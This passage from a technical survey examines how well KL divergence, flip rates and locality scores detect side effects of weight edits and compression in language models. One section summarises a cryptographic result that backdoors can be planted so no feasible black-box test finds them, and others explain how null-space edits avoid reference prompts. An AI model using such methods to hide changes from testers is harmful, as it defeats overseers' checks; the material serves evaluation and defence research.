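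With a sample that large, the null space is only approximate, because a hundred thousand varied vectors in 14,336 dimensions will normally leave no direction completely unused. Fang and colleagues use the eigenvalues of K₀K₀ᵀ to measure how strongly the sample uses each direction. They note that these are rarely exactly zero and treat any below 0.01 as zero. *EvoEdit* (2025) gives the same reason for using a threshold. The protected vectors can therefore keep small components in the directions that the edit uses, like (1, 0, 0.01) in the table. Exact protection is possible only for lists of prompts too short to cover much.

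The projection can also enlarge side effects elsewhere. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) points out that a projected edit almost vanishes for inputs in the heavily used directions, but also loses strength on the new fact if the fact's key lies partly in those directions. Suppose the new fact's key is (0.995, 0, 0.1) and only the third direction is free. Because the edit can act only on the component of 0.1, u has to be ten times the wanted shift. Another prompt whose third component is 0.8 then moves by eight times the wanted shift, while the protected prompts don't move at all.

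In practice, AlphaEdit's projection seems to have very little effect. Yang and colleagues found that on Llama-3-8B-Instruct only a few dozen directions exceed the threshold, so the projection leaves most edits almost unchanged. Switching it off barely affected the editing scores. Most of the protection came from a separate penalty on the overall size of the edit. When they lowered the threshold to protect more directions, the edits disturbed related facts less but failed more often.

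If 100,000 facts load heavily on a few dozen directions and only lightly on thousands of others, a reference set of a hundred ordinary prompts presumably does the same. An edit confined to the lightly used directions would then produce only small changes on any of the prompts, even if together the prompts span the whole space.

The protection also depends on which vectors are in the list. *X-Edit* (2026) applies the method to models that read medical images and claims that preserved knowledge stays undisturbed, but its list contains only one summary vector for each image. The algebra doesn't protect the vectors for the image's separate patches, which later layers can mix back into the summary.

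Suresh and Hariharan (2026) note in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* that AlphaEdit computes its null space once, from a fixed sample, so its guarantee covers only the sample taken at that time. To protect earlier edits as well, an editor must add those edits' vectors to the protected list. According to a bound in *ManiEdit* (2026), each protected batch uses up at most as many dimensions as it has independent vectors. In that paper's experiments, this kind of protection cut the median interference with earlier edits by a factor of about 30 but did not eliminate it.

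Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the space eventually fills up, because AlphaEdit worked well on four models for 2,000 edits and badly on all four at 5,000. That doesn't explain why GPT-J's success rate fell to 48% at 5,000 edits but was back at 98% by 10,000, since a full space would not have emptied again. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is an artefact of the evaluation.

### Changes that no feasible search can find

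A tester who suspects a null-space edit can try more varied prompts, which will eventually include one with a large component along v. If the tester has both sets of weights, they can also subtract one from the other and read v from the difference.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, ask whether someone could alter a model in a way that even a determined tester would miss. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank tests the model on a random sample of held-out applications to estimate its accuracy on typical customers. But the company may have planted a *backdoor* that lets it use a secret key to get any customer's loan approved by making tiny changes to the application.

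"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that if one-way functions exist, every training procedure can be altered to plant a backdoor that is *black-box undetectable*. Someone who can query both the original and the altered model, but doesn't have the key, cannot feasibly find any input on which the two differ. A one-way function is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography, including digital signatures, relies on such functions.

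A black-box tester can send inputs to the model and see the outputs but can't look inside. The tester can choose each input based on all the earlier answers, which allows far more freedom than a fixed prompt list. The attacker sets a security parameter n in advance. An alteration is "undetectable" if, for every testing algorithm whose running time is bounded by a polynomial in n, the algorithm's advantage over guessing whether a model is honest or altered shrinks faster than one over any power of n as n grows. The theorem covers only feasible tests, since an unlimited search would still find the difference.

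Goldwasser and colleagues prove their results only for models that sort inputs into two classes or output a single number between −1 and 1. They don't treat models that generate text, although a language model's decision to answer or refuse is also a choice between two classes. The black-box result doesn't cover a tester who reads the weights, and they accept that inspection may reveal this kind of backdoor. They also prove that a tester who has the full weights and the training data can't detect some backdoors, but only for networks with one hidden layer of random features, and under more specific cryptographic assumptions.

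Even so, the theorem shows that, for the models it covers, no feasible prompt list can be trusted unconditionally, so a longer or cleverer list does not answer the null-space argument.

Limits on side effects estimated from random traffic still hold when an edit plants a backdoor that needs a key, because the affected inputs almost never occur in ordinary traffic. Those limits stop being useful once the key holder starts sending inputs, because the traffic then differs from what the tester sampled. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore recommend work on defences that don't depend on detection, such as checking that the developer ran the training procedure as agreed.

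### Designed and accidental edits

One reasonable reply is that both arguments concern edits designed to pass the tests, and most people who report a KL divergence on harmless prompts are not trying to deceive anyone. An accidental change is not designed to avoid the reference prompts, so it should show up on them about as often as anywhere else.

The geometry supports this for changes that are truly random. If v is a random unit vector in 14,336 dimensions, its dot product with any given unit vector typically has a magnitude of about 0.008. This holds for the reference prompts and for all other prompts, so the reference prompts would give a fair picture of the damage at that layer. The probability that a random v is exactly orthogonal to all the reference prompts is zero. Researchers have tested on real models whether compression behaves like this kind of generic noise.

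Weight edits are not random, though. MEMIT computes v from the key of the new fact and a sample of ordinary text, and the result points away from that text. Nobody intends to hide a side effect, but the reference prompts are likely to resemble the text that the edit avoids. So the line between designed and accidental edits depends less on anybody's motives than on whether the reference prompts, or text like them, helped to determine ΔW. They do whenever a researcher trains against ordinary text or picks among candidate edits by their KL. (Training a behaviour to appear only with a trigger can have a similar effect without any of this algebra.)

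The evidence on how far unplanned changes spread is mixed. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that GPT-J's scores on neighbouring facts declined continuously as MEMIT was used to edit 2,000 facts one after another. Scores also declined continuously with ROME, an older method. This shows that edits affect facts nobody meant to change. But neighbouring facts are the most likely to be affected, and 2,000 edits are a much larger intervention than one.

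Suresh and Hariharan's results suggest that side effects can be spread very unevenly. After 2,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 3 8B on a dataset of false facts, the score on closely related facts fell from 89.5% to 69.0%. After 2,000 edits on a question-answering dataset, accuracy on unrelated questions rose from 31.9% to 32.9%. The comparison is rough because the two datasets use different edits and scoring rules, but a reference set of unrelated questions could easily have missed the damage to the related facts.

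The damage became broad with more edits. After 10,000 edits, the same model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had dropped from about 0.6 to about 0.1. Almost any reference set would detect damage this broad, but we can learn little from it about a single small edit.

Yang and colleagues provide some evidence that a small reference set could represent many other prompts. They measured which weights the model's predictions on MMLU questions were most sensitive to, and penalised changes to those weights while editing unrelated facts. The model scored 75.7% on facts related to the edits, compared with 72.2% under a uniform penalty. Measuring the sensitivities on 50 questions worked nearly as well as on 2,000. So the weights that matter for one kind of prompt also matter, to some extent, for another. However, the gain of 3.5 points is modest, and it shows how to protect a model during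 an edit, not how well a reference set detects damage afterwards.

To rely on the claim that accidental changes spread, a researcher would need a track record for the editing method. They would make many edits without using the reference prompts, or text like them, to fit or select any of them. For each edit, they would measure the change on the reference set and then search much more widely, including prompts close to the edited fact, other languages and long documents. They would then calculate how often an edit that looks clean on the reference set causes large changes elsewhere.

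The rule of three then applies to edits instead of prompts, so if 300 randomly chosen edits produced no counterexample, the upper bound on the rate of counterexamples would be about 1%. That bound includes only the counterexamples the wider search can find, and the wider search will not cover everything either.

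## Compressed models: how divergence relates to changed decisions

A track record of that kind takes a lot of work to build for weight edits, but something close to it exists for compression. Publishers have released hundreds of compressed versions of some popular models, and anyone can make more by rounding the weights or deleting some of them. Compression is also the case where a reference set should work best. Nobody aims it at a particular behaviour, so the errors it causes should scatter over all inputs, including the reference prompts. If a KL score is a poor guide to how a compressed model behaves, it is probably an even worse guide to how an edited model behaves.

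Dutta and colleagues showed that accuracy can stay almost constant while many answers change. On a four-option question, only one of the three options a wrong answer can move to is right, so losses would far outnumber gains if right and wrong answers changed equally often. Wrong answers change more often because they tend to have a smaller *margin*, the gap in probability between the model's two most probable options, and noise overturns them more easily. On MMLU, Llama 2 70B had an average margin of 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. One four-bit version changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

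Suppose the original model gets 650 of 1,000 questions right, and the compressed model gets about 33 of those wrong. The compressed model also changes about 46 of the original's wrong answers, and if 40% of those changes are to the right option, 18 become right. In total, 51 answers have flipped between right and wrong, but the score has dropped by only 1.5 points. KL correlated closely with the number of flips in these experiments, with a rank correlation of 0.981 on MMLU. But a rank correlation doesn't show how many flips to expect from a KL of 0.01.

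### From KL to changed tokens

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, worked out how divergence converts into changed decisions. Felicio made 802 altered copies of 19 open models that had from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The copies were altered in nine unrelated ways, including rounding the weights, deleting small ones, removing whole layers and adding random noise. Using teacher forcing on five collections of text, Felicio measured the KL divergence, the total variation and whether the top token flipped at every position, then averaged each measure over the text.

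Total variation turned out to be almost the same number as the flip rate. The median ratio of flips to total variation was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. If the mean total variation is 0.03, then, roughly 3% of the top tokens have changed. KL needs a square root and a conversion factor:

$$\text{flip rate} \approx \kappa\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}, \qquad \kappa \text{ between } 0.130 \text{ and } 0.565$$

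The factor κ depends on both the model and the text.

| Mean KL (nats) | Flips if κ = 0.130 | Flips if κ = 0.565 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| 0.01 | 1.3% | 5.7% |
| 0.031 (the four-bit Llama 3 8B in llama.cpp's documentation) | 2.3% | 9.9% |

A KL of 0.01 nats means that between 1.3% and 5.7% of token choices changed, or about 6 to 28 positions in a 500-token answer. The share of changed choices scales with the square root of the KL, so reducing the KL tenfold removes only about two thirds of the changes.

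The square root appears because flips increase in proportion to a small shift in the logits, while KL increases with the square of the shift. Suppose compression slightly widens or narrows the gap between the top two logits at every position. The top token flips only where the shift narrows the gap and is larger than the original gap. If small gaps of every size are about equally common, doubling the shift doubles the number of positions with a gap smaller than the shift, and so doubles the flips.

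KL grows faster. Whatever probability one token gains, the others lose, and in the KL sum these gains and losses cancel almost exactly. What remains depends on the square of the shift. With two equally likely tokens, moving the logit gap by 0.1 gives a KL of 0.00125 nats, and moving it by 0.2 gives 0.0050, four times as much. Total variation only doubles, from 0.025 to 0.050, which is why it converts into flips without a square root. In symbols, for small shifts,

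$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_p(\Delta z) \qquad\qquad \text{flip rate} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\;\mathbb{E}|\Delta g|$$

Here Δz is the list of logit changes at one position, and Var_p is their variance, weighted by the original model's probabilities. Δg is the change in the gap between the top two logits, and ρ is the share of positions per nat of gap, measured close to a tie. The second formula includes a factor of one half because only shifts towards the runner-up can cause a flip, and compression shifts the gap in each direction about equally often. At positions with small gaps, a median of 50.4% of the shifts narrowed the gap.

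The approximation works up to a KL of about 0.25 nats. Beyond that, flips grow faster than the square root of the KL, and almost every token changes at two bits per weight.

### Why the factor depends on the text

The factor κ varies fourfold mostly because KL is averaged over tokens before the square root is taken. Suppose two texts of 100 tokens each have a mean KL of 0.01. In the first, every token has a KL of 0.01, so the average of the square roots is 0.1. In the second, ten tokens have a KL of 0.1 and the rest have none, so the average of the square roots is 0.032. The second text should therefore have about a third as many flips as the first.

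Real texts differ in this way. In worked answers to school maths problems, the models are nearly certain of most tokens, and a few uncertain ones account for most of the KL. In ordinary prose, the uncertainty is spread across many tokens. With the model held fixed, changing the text changed κ by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6.

This makes KL values from different reports hard to compare. Felicio took pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and checked whether the copy with the lower KL also had fewer flips. When both copies came from the same model and were tested on the same text, the one with the lower KL had more flips in only 0.2% of pairs. Across different models and texts, this happened in 10.8% of pairs, compared with 1.3% when total variation was used instead of KL. Someone who reports a KL on harmless prompts could therefore make it much more informative by adding the total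 variation, or just the flip rate, which come from the same calculation.

Compression is also partly directed. Four of the nine methods use a sample of text to decide which weights to round or delete, aiming to change the outputs on that sample as little as possible. When Felicio replaced the usual Wikipedia sample with Python files, the KL on a set of programming answers fell by a median of 28%. So even in this favourable case, a reference set that resembles the text used to guide the change makes the model look closer to the original.

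### Predictions that failed

Felicio wrote down five predictions before generating a new set of programming answers with eight of the models, because it is easy to find a regular pattern in data one has already seen. Two of the predictions held for all eight models. The exponent stayed close to one half, and the ratio of flips to total variation stayed between 0.98 and 1.05.

The other three, which all concerned KL, failed for at least half of the models:

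- Felicio had predicted κ to within 15% from how unevenly the KL was spread over tokens. This missed for five of the eight models.
- A related conversion, from the root of each token's KL to its total variation, left its predicted range for four.
- Every compression method was supposed to lie within 5.5% of a common curve relating KL to flips. This failed for all eight models, and the worst method was 43% off.

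The last criterion was probably too strict, since only 38% of the original data would have met it. Still, the methods deviated from the curve about three times as much on code as on the earlier texts. The typical deviation fell from 7.5% to 2.7% when Felicio replaced KL with total variation, a comparison that was not among the predictions.

A further test used three new models and, for some of the compressed copies, software that companies use to run such models. The ratio of flips to total variation was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 37 of the 38 copies. But on code, the median ratio for one model, Mistral-Nemo, was 0.91, below the predicted range, and a second model narrowly missed the range. Felicio also used each model's results on one text to predict its flips on another. The typical error was 10 to 16% with total variation and 34 to 53% with KL.

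Total variation measured on one set of texts can also be a poor guide to how many top tokens change on another. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* reports a mean total variation of about 1% on one set of texts for a version of Qwen3-8B with 5.7 bits per weight. On answers to 15 other prompts, 1.9% of the top tokens changed, nearly twice as many as expected if the ratio of changed tokens to total variation were 1.05.

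### Why the conversion may not hold for edits

No theorem requires the ratio of flips to total variation to be near one. Felicio proves a much weaker limit: a flip requires a total variation of at least half the original probability gap between the top two tokens. If the original model gave them 0.70 and 0.20, a flip at that position requires a total variation of at least 0.25. At a near-tie, the required total variation can be almost zero, so a change that acted mainly on near-ties could flip many tokens with very little total variation. The compressed models reached a median of 16% of the flips that this limit allows.

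The ratio is near one because compression moves the logits much as random noise would. Felicio simulated pure noise on the original models' outputs and reproduced the ratio with a median error of about 3%. Removing whole layers was the least noise-like of the nine methods, and it caused about 5% fewer flips than the common KL curve predicted.

A weight edit has a direction, so there is no general reason to expect it to behave like noise. In the invented example with tea and coffee, the total variation was 0.08 and the top token flipped every time, so the ratio of flip rate to total variation was 12.5. Felicio did not test fine-tuning and warns that for fine-tuned models the relation "must be checked, not assumed".

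The fine-tuned model in *RAISED* allows a rough check. It had a KL of 0.0010 on benign inputs and kept the same top token 99.3% of the time, which gives a κ of 0.22, well within the range for compression. But this is only one model, and benign inputs are where one would expect fine-tuning to look most like noise. The same check would be easy to run on many edits, and would also help show whether divergence outside an edit's intended scope predicts leakage.

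### Better or worse

Like KL, a flip rate can't show whether the model got worse. Nikolić and colleagues studied this with their 28 compressed versions of a Qwen model and 41 of Devstral, a 24-billion-parameter coding model. Across all versions of each model, KL looks like a good guide to quality. Its rank correlation with the average benchmark score was −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral.

Most of that correlation comes from badly damaged versions, which have both a high KL and a poor score. It disappears among the 17 Qwen versions closest to the original, which have a KL of at most 0.064. Among the 16 Devstral versions with a KL of at most 0.027, the correlation is −0.24, too weak to distinguish from chance in so small a group. Nikolić and colleagues tried 14 variants of the measurement, including the median KL, the rate of top-token agreement, longer contexts and KL on the answers alone,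 but none reliably ranked the versions close to the original.

Their explanation splits the change in score into volume and direction. Take a test with N questions and count the questions that exactly one of the two models gets right. This count is the volume, V. The direction, f, is the share of those questions that the compressed model gets right. Then

$$\text{new score} = \text{old score} + \frac{V\,(2f-1)}{N}$$

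With 1,000 questions and a volume of 60, the score stays the same if f is 0.5, falls by 1.2 points if f is 0.4, and rises by 1.2 points if f is 0.6. Among the near-original Devstral versions, as among the Qwen ones, KL correlated with volume (0.55) but not detectably with direction. A larger KL also went with a worse direction, but only among the heavily compressed versions.

Felicio shows the same thing with two pruned copies of Gemma 3 4B. Both had a KL of 0.10 on the maths problems, and their flip rates were nearly the same. The copy made by deleting the smallest weights lost 33.3 points of accuracy, while the copy made with Wanda, a method that chooses which weights to delete by both their size and how strongly typical inputs use them, gained 4.8.

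KL was a weak predictor of which programming problems a model version would fail, even when Nikolić and colleagues measured it on those same problems. For five Qwen versions close to the original, the typical KL was only 8 to 22% higher on the problems a version failed than on those it solved. The researchers also compared pairs of versions on problems that only one of the two had solved. The version with the lower KL on a problem was the one that solved it 42 to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

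The evidence for the near-original versions has weaknesses. Nikolić and colleagues chose the KL cut-offs so that the correlation below them was statistically undetectable, so the lack of correlation is partly a product of that choice. As a check, they selected the versions that kept at least 99% of the original score, whatever their KL, and found correlations of −0.07 and −0.23. But the scores in that group are nearly equal by design, which leaves very little variation for KL to explain. And with only 17 models, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true one anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5. They accept that the true value may not be zero. Their advice to use KL to discard damaged models, but not to choose among good ones, still seems right.

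### The 0.01 threshold

*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* added increasing amounts of random noise to the weights of six models and tested them on reasoning, knowledge, maths, code and retrieval. More encouragingly, all six kept their original accuracy as long as the KL stayed below 0.01. Above that, accuracy fell first in maths and code, and retrieval held up best.

This mostly agrees with the finding that KL can't rank near-original models. If no model loses accuracy below a KL of 0.01, there are no real differences in quality to rank in that range. Up to 5.7% of tokens still flip, by Felicio's conversion, but gains and losses roughly balance.

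Above a KL of 0.01, the same paper finds that accuracy falls roughly in a straight line as KL rises. That should give KL some power to rank models, which is in some tension with the results of Nikolić and colleagues, because their near-original groups extend well past 0.01. The explanation is probably that the slope differs greatly between models. A four-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B with a KL of 0.017 lost about 2% of its score, while a four-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B with a KL of 0.024 lost 0.1%. Nikolić and colleagues' Qwen model is evidently robust, because a version with a KL of 0.094 kept at least 99% of the original score. A decline of under 1% is no larger than the variation between repeated runs of an unmodified model, so a comparison of 17 versions could easily miss it.

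The threshold is much less useful for weight edits than it looks. It comes from random noise spread over all the weights, which is very different from a targeted edit. The hypothetical edit that shifts 1 prompt in 1,000 by 10 nats also has a mean KL of 0.01, but it isn't harmless. The six models were also tested on text that differs from other reference prompt sets, and a KL of 0.01 doesn't mean the same thing on different texts.

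Compression can also have side effects that don't change accuracy. A 4.7-bit version of Qwen3-8B matched the original's average benchmark score but wrote 2.2% more reasoning text on maths problems, which makes it slower and more expensive to run. The 5.7-bit version, whose probabilities were closer to the original's, showed no such increase.

### Rounding error near zero

The smallest KL values are hard to compute accurately because of the same cancellation that produces the square root. Suppose the original model gives two tokens 0.5 each, and the edited model gives them 0.5001 and 0.4999. The two terms of the KL sum are about −0.0001 and +0.0001, which add up to about 0.00000002. Each term is about 5,000 times larger than the sum, so a rounding error of 0.02% in either term is as large as the sum itself.

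*The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* measures the effect on a small Qwen model, using 16-bit arithmetic and 16,384 tokens of Wikipedia text. For two eight-bit versions of the model, PyTorch's standard function underestimated the mean KL by 19.0% and 4.4%, and gave an impossible negative value for 30.2% and 12.3% of the tokens. With the function's default averaging, the true mean was too small for the number format, so the reported KL for both versions was exactly zero, which a researcher could easily mistake for a perfect result.

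The usual advice to PyTorch users is to replace negative values with zero, which leaves the other errors in place. Even with a perfectly accurate function, more than 96% of the tokens were still off by at least 1%, because the program had already rounded the probabilities before passing them on. Computing KL directly from the logits, with a formula that avoids the cancellation, fixed the problem.

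Two runs of the same model can really differ, so accurate arithmetic doesn't remove the noise floor. Programs that generate text usually store intermediate results for earlier tokens instead of recomputing them, which slightly changes the rounding. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the true KL between running an unmodified model with and without these stored results was 0.0011 nats, so an edit's KL of 0.001 could be entirely noise.

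Flips have a noise floor too. Felicio found that rounding in BF16 left the top two tokens exactly tied at a median of 1.16% of positions, where even a tiny disturbance determines which token is chosen. Two programs running the same unmodified model chose different top tokens at two of 1,024 positions (0.20%). This estimate is rough, but it suggests that a flip rate of a few tenths of a percent is hard to distinguish from zero.

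### Detecting that a model has changed at all

A company that runs a model on its own servers might replace it with a compressed or retrained version without telling users, who can't see the weights. Researchers have built tests to detect such replacements, and some need very little text.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates. Because these values vary between requests, the researchers average them for each candidate over several requests and compare the averages from two periods. To test whether the difference exceeds the noise, they repeatedly shuffle the replies between the periods and count how often a random split produces a difference as large.

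They tried this on 290 altered copies of five models. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning on a single conversation, although detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights far less, was difficult. Prompts of up to 33 tokens worked only about 1% better than the prompt "x". They also monitored 189 commercial services every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. Of the four companies whose responses they describe, two did not reply and two said they couldn't share details.

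Many services don't reveal log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost equally likely. It sets the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is, to its minimum. If one token is clearly the most likely, the model then gives it every time, and a small change to the weights makes no visible difference. When two tokens are nearly tied, the reply varies between requests, and a minute change to the weights can make the model give the same one every time. Such prompts are easy to find by sending random inputs three times each and keeping those that get different replies.

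The same mechanism determines when answers flip in compressed models. It makes questions with one obvious answer a poor choice for a reference set, because the model is so confident that even a fairly large shift in the logits produces little KL divergence and no flips. Much smaller changes would show up in a set with many near-ties.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole passages of text. They ask two models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia, about ten times each, and check whether the continuations differ more between the models than within each model's own set. In the median case, the test detected an alteration such as compression or watermarking 77.4% of the time. It found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models produced different text from Meta's published weights.

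All these tests detect only whether a model has changed, which a researcher who has just edited it already knows. The one-letter test works because ordinary fine-tuning changes nearly all the weights, which slightly alters the reply to almost any prompt. The reply to "x" would shift in much the same way whether the new version had become politer, forgotten Portuguese or started to give dangerous medical advice. Chauvin and colleagues say that their method doesn't show what kind of change occurred, and they suggest using it as a cheap alarm that prompts a fuller investigation.

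It is also hard to interpret a result in which the near-tie prompts show no change after a weight edit. The theory behind these prompts guarantees sensitivity to almost every direction of weight change, in the sense that they would respond to a direction picked at random. Methods such as AlphaEdit instead choose directions that the model hardly uses when processing ordinary text, so the guarantee may not cover those directions.

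One result favours reference sets. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples of computer code, then tested it only on the Wikipedia snippets. After 42 training steps, the test could already detect the change more than half the time. Fine-tuning all of a model's weights on one subject evidently changes its writing on others, so ordinary prompts have a fair chance of revealing it. But the change was easier to detect when the training text also came from Wikipedia, and a small change on Wikipedia prompts doesn't show how much the code the model writes has changed.

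## Knowledge editing and unlearning: side effects that the usual prompts missed

An edit that changes one fact should change almost nothing else, so testers have to guess where damage is likely. Researchers who work on knowledge editing mostly check facts that resemble the edited one. If those facts stay the same, they say the edit has *locality*, or specificity, and their papers usually report a locality score. Recent studies suggest that some of these scores would have been about the same even if the edits had done far more damage.

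### How editors score locality

CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements for testing edits, also includes prompts about neighbouring facts that an edit should leave unchanged. For example, if an edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, the prompts are about the mother tongue of other native French speakers, such as Montesquieu. The edited model passes if it gives "French" a higher probability than "English".

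ZsRE, the other common dataset, has unrelated questions with a fixed answer key. A strict evaluator requires the whole answer to match. Most evaluators are more lenient. They feed in the correct answer token by token and count how many of its tokens the model would have predicted.

*Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) and *KLOD* report how often the edited model agrees with the original on prompts outside the intended scope, regardless of whether the answers are right. This is close to counting flips on a reference prompt set.

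The measured side effects of an edit depend heavily on which neighbouring facts are tested. CounterFact's neighbours share an answer with the edited fact but concern other subjects, while the RippleEdits dataset includes facts about the same subject. For example, if an edit moves a footballer to a new team, the player's nationality should stay the same. A single MEMIT edit to GPT-J lowers the average CounterFact score only from 0.83 to 0.82. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* reports that, of the RippleEdits facts that a MEMIT edit should have left unchanged, GPT-J got 65.9% right before the edit and wrong after it. The average over five methods was 64.7%, and AlphaEdit did worst, at 71.2%.

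A likely reason is that these methods usually attach the new fact to the last token of the subject's name, so the edit acts on any prompt that contains the name. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, since CounterFact only compares two words while the RippleEdits measure requires the right answer.

### Stating the edit in the prompt

In 2023, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues showed that the CounterFact score was fragile. They put a statement of the edit in front of each neighbouring prompt. The question about Montesquieu, for example, followed the sentence "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English," although the right answer for him was still French.

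| GPT-J | Usual prompts | Edit stated first |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 |

The unedited model also does worse on the harder prompts, perhaps because language models tend to repeat words they have just seen. Relative to the unedited model, the damage from ROME rises from 4 points on the usual prompts to 30 on the harder ones, and the damage from MEMIT rises from 1 point to 23. The best-performing method also changes, from MEMIT to fine-tuning.

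The KL measurements show the same pattern. Stating the edit first raised mean KL about fivefold for ROME and elevenfold for MEMIT, but the published values are implausibly small. ROME's mean KL on the harder prompts is listed as 0.000018, yet the gap between the probabilities of the correct and the inserted word moved by 0.23 on average, which requires a mean KL of at least 0.026 nats. PyTorch's KL function averages by default, and the published values are probably averages over the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens instead of sums. If so, ROME's true mean KL was about 0.9 nats, and comparing the published number with a modern threshold such as 0.01 would be badly misleading.

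### A score that hardly moves

Liu and colleagues tested the locality scores by making edits that should differ greatly in their side effects. They used MEMIT to insert 2,000 false facts from MCF, a version of CounterFact, into Llama-3-8B-Instruct in one batch. They repeated this with five values of λ, the penalty for disturbing background text, spread over four orders of magnitude around the usual 15,000. The average disturbance to background text in the first edited layer varied almost 3,000-fold.

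| Penalty λ | Prefers old answer to new (%) | Mean KL (nats) | Top token unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.3 | 0 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 0.015 | 95.4 |
| 150,000 | 89.2 | 0.127 | 86.5 |
| 15,000 | 87.7 | 0.431 | 76.8 |
| 1,500 | 87.2 | 0.539 | 74.3 |
| 150 | 87.1 | 0.552 | 74.1 |

With the weakest penalty, a quarter of the top tokens had changed, but the answer-comparison score was only 2.2 points below the unedited model's. With the strongest penalty, the score was slightly above the unedited model's.

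The score saturates because it records only which of two answers is more probable. Suppose the original model gives the old answer a probability of 60% and the new one 0.1%, and the edited model gives them 5% and 4%. The edited model still passes, despite the large drop in the old answer's probability, because the old answer remains more probable than the new one. The score would register damage only if the inserted answer, which is just one of the possible wrong answers, became more probable than the old one.

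A model can also pass without having learned the fact. Liu and colleagues used another language model to classify the test facts by whether Llama had learned them before any edit. Llama favored the listed answer 97.6% of the time for facts it had learned and 81.2% for facts it hadn't. The second figure is high partly because some of an answer's probability doesn't depend on the question. For instance, "Institute of Technology" is likely to follow "Massachusetts" whatever the question was.

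Scoring against an answer key works even worse. Llama knew about a third of the ZsRE test facts, and its token-by-token accuracy was 40.6% on those and 37.6% on the rest, so the score barely depends on whether the model knows the fact. After 2,000 ZsRE edits at the usual penalty, this accuracy rose from 38.5% to 43.4%, though the top token stayed the same on only 43.6% of the questions. PMET, another editing method, raised accuracy to 47.8% and left the top token unchanged on just 13.1%. A reader who saw only the accuracy would conclude that PMET had improved the model's knowledge of unrelated facts.

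The edits probably changed how the model begins an answer. Before editing, Llama's replies matched the answer key exactly on only 0.5% of the questions whose answers it knew, so it seldom gave the answer alone. Two thousand edits that each insert an answer alone may well have taught it to do so. That would be a large side effect, but not a loss of knowledge.

The old scores were worse in some settings than in others. On MCF, the answer comparison ranked the five penalties correctly and misplaced only the unedited model, so its main fault on Llama was that its scores varied so little. Over all six rows, its rank correlation with the disturbance was 0.87, compared with 0.20 for the answer key. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same comparison fell from 85.5 to 68.5 as the penalty weakened, a drop that is easy to notice.

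The compressed range matters when editors choose between methods. On MCF, AlphaEdit and MEMIT look about equally safe by the answer comparison, at 87.2 and 87.7. But AlphaEdit has a higher mean KL (0.63 to 0.43) and leaves the top token unchanged on fewer prompts (71.2% to 76.8%). On ZsRE, AlphaEdit scores higher against the answer key, 45.3 to 43.3, but its KL is again higher, 0.92 to 0.59. The higher KL fits the evidence that AlphaEdit's null space is only approximate. Liu and colleagues made all their edits in a single batch, so the methods might rank differently when edits are made one after another.

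They also ranked ten editing methods on each dataset and compared the two rankings. The rank correlation was 0.97 for top-token agreement, 0.75 for KL, and 0.28 for the answer key. For the more lenient scores it was −0.09, about what random rankings would give.

The study scores only the prediction after the final token of the query, so it can't tell whether an edit changed the answer or only its first word. Its yardstick is the strength of the penalty, which KL tracks almost by construction, because the penalty restrains changes to internal vectors and those changes move the logits. That makes KL a sensitive measure of disturbance, but Liu and colleagues didn't test whether it tracks damage that a user would notice. Two thousand edits are also a heavy intervention. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* repeats some of its checks after 1, 10, 25, 50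 and 100 edits, in three different orders, which better shows when side effects begin to accumulate.

### Comparing what the two models write

Reading the models' answers would settle many of these questions, but it's hard to read thousands of pairs and report the differences without imagining some of them. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues automated the job in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026). Their procedure has five steps:

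1. Sort the prompts into groups on similar subjects.
2. Have the original and edited models both write free-text answers to every prompt.
3. Show a language model 20 answers from each model in a group, and ask it to describe how the two sets differ.
4. Give that description to a second language model, the judge, along with an answer to a prompt that played no part in step 3. The judge doesn't know which model wrote the answer, and rates from 0 to 100 how well it fits the description of the original model.
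5. Test whether the ratings separate the two models better than chance.

The last step needs a correction for multiple tests, because about seven of 135 false descriptions would pass a test at the 5% level by chance. Pope and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with 0.05 × i/135. It keeps every description up to the last one whose p-value falls below its threshold. On average, no more than about 5% of the descriptions it keeps should be false. The Bonferroni correction would apply the strictest threshold, 0.05/135, to every description and miss more real differences.

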